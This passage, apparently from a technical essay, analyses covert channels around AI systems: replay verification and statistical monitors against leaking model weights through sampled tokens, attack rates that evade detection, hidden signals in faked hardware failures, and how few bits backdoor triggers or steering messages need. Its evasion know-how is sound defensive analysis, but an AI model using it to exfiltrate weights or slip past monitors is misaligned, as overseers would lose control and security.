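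The slowdown also depends on what the model is writing. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) found that the slowdown dropped from about 200-fold to between 60- and 118-fold when the attacker also chose the prompts.

### What the verifier has to trust

Above all, the sender must have no influence over the seed. A sender who can choose the seed can encode a message in that choice and still output exactly the tokens the seed produces. This is the counterpart of choosing a model's noise to change its behaviour. By the entropy cap, a freely chosen 32-bit seed can carry up to 32 bits per reply, and replay would find no mismatches. A sender who can restart a reply with new seeds has a similar choice. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted generator that ties each seed to its request, and a limit on retries that auditors can check.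 Their most general bound holds even if the sender and receiver know the seed, as long as they cannot choose it.

An operator and a verifier who don't trust each other can each supply random bits and mix them, as long as each commits to its bits before seeing the other's. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes this method for the random fields in a data centre's network traffic.

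Replay verification also relies on the following assumptions:

- The log contains every message that leaves the server, each matched to a request, and nobody can alter it.
- The verification server runs the correct code and does not itself leak the weights.
- The sender cannot predict which replies the verifier will check. The sample can then be small: if 1 percent of replies carry hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.
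- The sender has no other way out, such as the timing of replies.

The scheme does not stop a thief who copies a backup or uses a developer's credentials, or a customer who trains a new model on the old one's ordinary answers. It also misses messages hidden in the timing of hardware failures. In a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run the models), Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day. A sender who fakes these failures can encode up to 13 bits in each one by choosing where in an 8,000-token reply it occurs. This could leak about 1,200 bits a day, even though every token sent is correct.

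### Pooling evidence over many replies

Rinberg and colleagues scored tokens one at a time and left open how to combine the scores. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this problem. In its tests of four models, ordinary hardware differences changed 0.40 to 1.75 percent of tokens. *MarginGate* (2026) reports similar rates, 0.36 to 0.59 percent, for a small Llama model when only the number of simultaneous requests varied. Between 41 and 87 percent of honest replies contained at least one mismatch, so a sender can hide a leak among them.

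Honest mismatches occur mostly where the sampler's top two tokens are nearly tied. The monitor therefore notes whether a reply contains a mismatch at a position where the gap between them exceeded a set threshold. Let A be 1 if it does and 0 if not, and let q be an upper estimate of how often this happens in honest replies. The evidence starts at 1, and each reply multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where the monitor sets λ, the strength of its reaction, using earlier replies only.

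Suppose q = 0.1 and λ = 5. A reply with such a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. If 10 percent of honest replies contain a mismatch, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so honest traffic does not make the evidence grow on average. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200. The actual monitor averages the evidence from seven thresholds and raises the alarm at 200. Its chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 1 percent, including the risk of misjudging q. This guarantee holds only if the monitored replies come from the same mix of prompts, and the same model, hardware and software, as the honest replies used to estimate q.

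With the best choice of λ, the logarithm of the evidence grows with each reply, on average, by the relative entropy between the sender's rate of such replies and the honest rate. A sender who raises the rate from 10 to 50 percent adds 0.51 nats per reply and reaches the alarm level of 5.3 nats after about ten replies. A sender who raises it to 20 percent reaches that level after about 120 replies. A sender who keeps to the honest rate gives this test no evidence.

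Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated two kinds of sender. The simpler one did not know the seed, so it could not tell where a rounding error would be believable. It leaked 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, and the monitor caught it in all 1,000 simulated streams for every model, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. The other sender knew the seed and could make its changes resemble rounding errors. The table shows how often the monitor caught this sender within 250 replies at two leak rates.

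| Model | Honest mismatches | Caught at the lower rate | Caught at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 45.9% (0.018 bits per token) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0% (0.024) | 1.7% (0.046) |

No honest stream triggered the alarm. The two models with the most honest mismatches gave the sender the most cover. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, but four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. The 1,000 streams for each setting also reused the same 250 replies, so they are not independent trials.

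Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the classifier from the earlier scheme. It labels a token that is unlikely given the seed as dangerous if the model ranked it far down, and as merely suspicious if the model ranked it near the top. The test raised an alarm at the first dangerous token, a rule that Rinberg and colleagues had not prescribed. Under this rule, the classifier missed the simpler leak in every stream and gave a false alarm in every matching honest stream. It missed the leak because the leak used only tokens the model ranked highly, which never counted as dangerous.

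The 0.5 percent figure limits a sender only if the defender also reacts when suspicious tokens become common, because Rinberg and colleagues derived it from honest traffic, in which such tokens are rare. The simpler leak from Qwen3-30B-A3B ran at an estimated 0.12 bits per token, above the 0.09 that the figure implies.

### Reproducing the rounding errors

A defender could expose any information disguised as rounding errors by predicting the errors exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that modern inference software usually gives bit-for-bit identical results under identical conditions. The defender needs to know the type of GPU, the software versions, the exact weights, how the work was divided among GPUs, and how many requests ran together at each step. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPUs' rounding on ordinary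 processors. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate values in part of a Qwen model.

With an exact replay, a single wrong token would prove a fault or a leak. The program so far covers only NVIDIA GPUs and does not handle mixture-of-experts models, although Cankaya expects it could. Some older software also adds numbers in an order that varies unpredictably between runs, and a log of the settings is not enough to reproduce that order. If the sender can choose a setting, such as how many requests to run together, that choice may carry a little information.

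*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) applies the same idea to agreements that limit the use of AI computing power, a problem much like the one Simmons faced with the test ban. The more accurately a permitted computation predicts each output token, the less room the output has to carry the results of undeclared work.

### Large and small secrets

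A limit on bits per token protects a secret only if the secret is large compared with the traffic. The table is based on a leak of 0.01 bits per token and an output of 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, the speed Cankaya and colleagues use in their estimates.

| Secret | Tokens needed | Time on one GPU | Time on 200,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 25,600 | 13 seconds | Less than a millisecond |
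| 1 TB of weights | 800 trillion | 12,700 years | 23 days |

An intruder who controls every reply from a very large cluster could practically steal the model's weights, though one who controls a single GPU could not. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that at 0.1 bits per token, roughly the leak rate still possible under replay verification of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the cluster could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to leak a 1 TB model in under three days. The defender would have to reduce the rate to about 0.00006 bits per token to make this take ten years. Even at that reduced rate, a single GPU could leak a 256-bit key in 34 minutes.

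Pooled detection has the same weakness. The undetected leak of 0.030 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B amounts to about 2,100 bits over 250 replies, enough for eight keys. Assuming replies of average length, even the simpler leak could have carried about 470 to 740 bits before the median alarm on three of the four models, but only about 130 on the fourth, Llama-3.2-3B.

An alarm that comes after a key has leaked is still useful if the operator can replace the key before anyone uses it. But Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief might copy an encrypted backup of the weights by some other route and then need only the small key that decrypts it. Replacing that key would not help, because the old one still opens the stolen copy. The operator therefore has to keep such keys away from the servers that answer customers.

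## How much influence a given number of bits allows

A limit on the rate of a leak does not protect a small secret. Nor does a limit on the rate of an incoming channel stop a sender who needs only a few bits to steer an AI. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed how badly capacity can mislead about short messages. In their example, a noiseless channel carries one bit per use but keeps slowing down. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and the nth takes 2ⁿ⁻¹. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks in all, so the capacity in bits per tick is

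lim n/(2ⁿ − 1) = 0

Although its capacity is zero, the channel delivers any 4-bit message in 15 ticks without error. If a tick lasts a millisecond, 20 bits take about 17 minutes and 40 bits take about 35 years. Zero capacity correctly describes very long messages, but a thief who wants one parcel in the right-hand bin needs only the first tick. Another channel in the same paper delivers 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise afterwards, and its capacity is also zero. A sender who obeys the square-root law has zero capacity too.

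Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. Under this criterion, a designer decides whether to tolerate a covert message of n bits that arrives within time τ with ρ percent fidelity. A designer might accept a 10-bit message that takes a week but not one that takes a second, and could tighten the criterion for more sensitive secrets.

Another of their examples shows why lowering the capacity may not be enough. In a shared database, an update goes through only if none of 15 users votes against it. One user can signal a 1 to the user making the update by voting no, and a 0 by voting yes, although a no from any of the other 13 turns the 0 into a 1. If the designer makes everyone else vote no at random 10 percent of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit per tick to 0.15. But the signaller can still send a single bit by repeating the same vote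 for 16 ticks, because at least one update goes through 99 percent of the time if the bit is 0, and none does if it is 1. Meanwhile, when all 15 users are honest and vote no this often, an update needs nearly five attempts on average.

Carrara and Adams (2016), in *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, distinguish between systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information gets through and those that fail only if information flows fast enough. They argue that Shannon capacity is the wrong measure of the risk, particularly for the first kind, and propose steganographic capacity instead. An AI that a short command can redirect is a system of the first kind.

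### The most that k bits can do

A limit on the total number of bits does restrict short messages. Suppose a sender wants an AI to hit some target, such as fetching a particular parcel, and can send it k bits. Now replace the message with k fair coin tosses. Whatever message the sender would have chosen, the tosses match it with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the AI then hits the target as often as it would with the real message. Therefore

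P(hit | noise) ≥ 2⁻ᵏ P(hit | message)

and so

P(hit | message) ≤ 2ᵏ P(hit | noise)

Whatever code the sender uses, k bits can raise the probability of hitting a target by at most a factor of 2ᵏ. If noise would hit the target with probability p, the sender needs at least log₂(1/p) bits to guarantee a hit. Forcing an unlikely token is one case of this bound, which applies to any system.

For example, a warehouse has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 shelves, and only the sender knows which one holds the jewellery. Real noise contains no information about the shelf, so the robot has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of picking the right one. With 10 bits, the sender can raise this to at most 1 in 1,024, for instance by sending the first ten binary digits of the shelf's number and letting the robot guess the rest. With 20 bits, the robot can go straight to the jewellery. A limit of 10 bits makes success about a thousand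 times less likely than 20 bits would, provided the robot gets only one attempt. If it can keep looking, 10 bits are enough for it to find the jewellery within 1,024 attempts.

The k in this bound is the length of the message, and mutual information can't replace it. Suppose a wire delivers the whole 20-bit shelf number half the time and otherwise reports a fault. The mutual information is 10 bits, but the robot finds the jewellery half the time, while the bound with k = 10 would allow only once in 1,024. If the wire works only 1 percent of the time, the mutual information is 0.2 bits, yet the robot succeeds about 10,000 times as often as it would with noise.

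For N equally likely targets and mutual information I, a result called Fano's inequality gives a weaker limit:

P(hit) ≤ (I + 1)/log₂ N

This allows the first wire a success rate of up to 55 percent and the second up to 6 percent. Limiting the average information per use therefore gives a much weaker guarantee than limiting the length of the message.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A sender may also want the same outcome whatever state the AI is in. In the 1950s the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby studied a regulator that tries to keep an outcome steady while disturbances push it around. Suppose that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If there are D possible disturbances and the regulator has R responses, it must use at least one response for D/R or more of the disturbances, and these still lead to different outcomes. The regulator can therefore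 never reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. In terms of entropy,

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

If a robot's arm can stop at any of 16 positions around a circle, and a sender can turn it by 0, 4, 8 or 12 positions, the sender can bring it into a chosen quarter of the circle. This leaves four possible positions, or 2 bits of uncertainty if all 16 starting positions were equally likely. A sender who can turn the arm by any number of positions can always bring it to the same position.

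Even a sender with enough responses has to know where the arm started to choose the right one. Ashby's later work with Roger Conant included this requirement. As *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains, their regulator receives an input from the system before it acts, and the outcome depends on both the action and the system.

### What the sender has to know about the AI

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculated how much such knowledge is worth. Let X be the state of a system, X′ its state after a controller has acted, and C the action the controller chose. Then

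H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left side is the entropy the controller removes. ΔH_open is the most that any controller could remove by acting blindly, starting from any distribution of states, and I(X;C) is the information that the controller's choice carries about the system. Each bit of this information lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what blind action can achieve.

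The proof in Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, looks separately at the occasions when the controller chooses a particular action c. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind controller that always chose c would do, so

H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_open

Averaging over the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open. An observer who doesn't know the action is, on average, at least as uncertain about X′ as one who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Since H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information I(X;C), the theorem follows.

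Their main example is a controlled-NOT gate. The system is a single bit, which the controller can leave alone (C = 0) or flip (C = 1). If the bit is fair, it stays fair under either action, so a controller that can't read it removes no entropy. A controller that can read the bit flips it whenever it is 1, so the result is always 0. This uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy. If the controller's sensor is wrong one time in ten, the final bit has a 10% chance of being 1 and an entropy of 0.469 bits. The controller has then removed 0.531 bits, exactly the amount of information the sensor gave it.

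A sender who doesn't know how the sorting robot responds to static is in the same position as the blind controller, but may need very little information to gain control. The robot's maker might have tossed a coin to decide which bin the robot chooses when a line of static begins with 0, and wired it to choose the other bin when the line begins with 1. The sender then needs only one bit of information about the wiring for full control. A sender therefore needs information about the AI as well as a channel into it, and a designer can restrict either.

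The sender doesn't need to know the AI's state if the AI has a response that leads to the same result from every state. An operator who presses a robot's stop button removes all uncertainty about what the robot will do next without knowing what it was doing before. Similarly, if a model obeys every instruction in a certain format, anyone who knows the format can steer the model without knowing its state.

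Removing entropy does not guarantee the outcome the sender wants, and Touchette and Lloyd describe it only as a prerequisite for control.

Their theorem covers a single time step. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, considered an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment with n states and has m possible actions in each. The agent can see which state it is in and collects rewards that depend on the state. If all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, then learning which policy is optimal provides exactly

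n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the effects of some actions turns an environment in which one policy is best into an environment in which another is best. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments.

If the environment is an AI with 100 states, and a sender can choose among four signals in each state, the best policy for steering it contains 200 bits of information about how it responds. The sender has to obtain this information in advance, for example from the AI's published weights or from trials. But the result assumes that the sender starts out knowing nothing about the AI. A sender who knows that the AI reads English can already predict many of its responses, and a good policy may require less information than the best one.

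### Small triggers for large behaviours

The number of bits in a message limits how many alternatives it can select among, but doesn't limit the size of the effects. One bit might decide whether a warehouse robot sends a single parcel left or right, or whether it empties the whole warehouse into a lorry. If the robot already has a program for emptying the warehouse, the sender doesn't have to transmit it. Similarly, the sender only has to supply the trigger for a planted backdoor, because whoever planted it has already supplied the behaviour.

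How long a trigger must be depends on how rarely it should go off by accident, not on whether it moves one parcel or all of them. If a k-bit message always produces a behaviour, noise produces it with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ. A one-bit trigger would go off half the time, so a tester would notice it immediately. If exactly one 10-bit line is a trigger, a test with 3,000 random lines has a 95 percent chance of revealing it. A 64-bit trigger would almost certainly never appear in such a test, though it is only as long as eight characters of ordinary text.

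The comparison with coin tosses does limit harm relative to the harm that noise would cause. For any measure of damage that is never negative,

E[damage | message] ≤ 2ᵏ E[damage | noise]

If real static causes an average of one cent of damage per parcel, ten chosen bits can raise the average to at most $10.24. But to use this limit, a designer has to know the average under noise, and a rare disaster can account for most of it. If one line in 1,024 causes $1 million of damage, the true average is about $977. A designer who tested 100 random lines would see no damage 91 percent of the time, and might conclude that the static was harmless.

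A common safeguard for language models has a similar problem. Developers who train a model with rewards often penalise the relative entropy between its behaviour and that of a trusted base model, which learned by imitation. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) argues that this may not prevent unwanted behaviour. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator can't be sure what the person it imitates would do, so it must give some probability to actions that person would never take. Training with rewards can then make those actions more likely. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward also tend to be simple to describe, and an open-minded imitator should be especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviours.

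A small number of bits can be enough to make a model follow a harmful policy. If the base model would follow the policy throughout a task with a probability of one in a million, making it do so every time requires only about 20 bits of relative entropy, or 0.02 bits per token over a 1,000-token task.

### How much one observed bit can unlock

John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can allow. Optimisation here means narrowing the possible outcomes, so making one of 2ⁿ equally likely outcomes certain counts as n bits. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* gives the answer "arbitrarily many". The post describes a world in which an agent observes some bits and then chooses a longer string as its action. If the beginning of the string matches the observed bits, the world copies the rest to a target. The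 observed bits work like a password, and an agent that has them can copy any amount to the target.

Suppose the password is a single fair bit and the target is a register of 1,000 random bits. An agent that can't see the password guesses it correctly half the time. The register holds what the agent wants if the guess is right and random bits otherwise, which leaves 501 bits of entropy. An agent that sees the password always succeeds, which leaves no entropy. Observing one bit therefore removes 501 bits of entropy but only doubles the agent's chance of getting exactly the contents it wants, in line with the 2ᵏ bound.

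Touchette and Lloyd's theorem still holds, because ΔH_open is a maximum over all starting distributions. In some of these, the password is certain to be 0, so a blind agent that always enters 0 removes all 1,000 bits. The theorem is therefore of little use for locks, because ΔH_open is already as large as the entropy reduction that knowing the password makes possible.

The value of a bit depends on what the agent already knows. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, illustrates this with a guessing game. A computer picks a random 5-bit string, and a player who has seen some of the bits guesses the whole string. The output is 00000 if the guess is right and the computer's string if it is wrong. The player tries to minimize the output's entropy.

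| Bits the player sees | Chance of a correct guess | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 bits |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 bits |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 bits |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 bits |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 bits |
| 5 | 1 | 0 bits |

Every bit doubles the chance of guessing correctly, but the first bit reduces entropy by less than 0.1 bits and the last reduces it by 2.83. A sender who already has most of an AI's trigger may gain far more from one more bit than from all the earlier ones combined.

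Readers of the post about passwords questioned whether the observed bit accounts for the optimisation. One gave the example of stealing a leading player's account in an online game. The login details might be 40 bits long and give control over resources worth 1,000 bits of optimisation, but only to someone who already knows how the game works. The post's author replied that a full description of the world's rules always takes more bits than the optimisation it makes possible. But rules are often regular, so people can know them in a much shorter form, and the reply therefore does not restore a strict limit.

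Another reader argued that a switch between two very specific futures provides only 1 bit of optimisation, since whoever built the switch had already excluded all the others. This disagreement is mostly about what to compare the result with. Flipping the switch has an enormous effect relative to everything that might have happened, but it is a binary choice if we consider only the two futures the switch allows. Considering only those two futures is better for deciding who is responsible for the outcome, but it doesn't measure how bad the outcome is.

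The post also considers practical limits on such leverage. If the agent doesn't know some of the rules by which the world changes, those changes gradually scramble the bits its plan relies on. In a world of N bits where a fraction u of the operations are unknown, the number of usable bits after t operations is

n(t) = n(0) e^(−ut/N)

With a million bits and 1 percent of the operations unknown, half the usable bits are lost after about 69 million operations. A sender who wants a small signal to have a particular effect much later therefore has to either know the system in great detail or find a system that corrects its own errors.

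### When a limit on bits protects an AI

A limit on bits protects an AI from long and specific instructions that it would be unlikely to carry out by chance. It does little against a sender who only has to choose among behaviours the AI already has. Suppose a designer lets through 20 bits in total:

| What the sender wants | Bits needed for certainty | Best chance with 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of 16 equally likely behaviours | 4 | Certain |
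| One of 1,048,576 equally likely shelves | 20 | Certain |
| A particular sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 10% | 66 | About 1 in 95 trillion |
| A particular 256-bit key, which the AI doesn't know | 256 | About 1 in 10⁷¹ |

The designer has to count all the bits that the AI can combine. A limit of one bit per parcel allows a total of 20 bits after 20 parcels if the robot remembers what it received. Clearing its memory after every parcel would prevent this, unless the robot writes notes that it reads later.

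How many bits a behaviour requires also depends on the AI. A simple robot with no program for emptying a warehouse would need instructions for thousands of movements. A more capable robot can plan the movements itself, so the sender may need only a short order, or only a trigger if someone has trained the robot to respond to one. As an AI learns to do more on its own, a bit limit that once kept out dangerous instructions may let them through in a shorter form. The designer should reconsider the limit after every upgrade to the AI, even if the channel has not changed.

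If the limit is low enough, the designer can also test every possible message in a given situation, as with the 1,024 lines of static. A 20-bit limit requires about a million runs, which is often feasible in a simulation, but a 64-bit limit allows 1.8 × 10¹⁹ messages, far too many to try. Testing every message finds a trigger that random testing would probably miss, and the designer can then remove the behaviour it triggers or disconnect the input.
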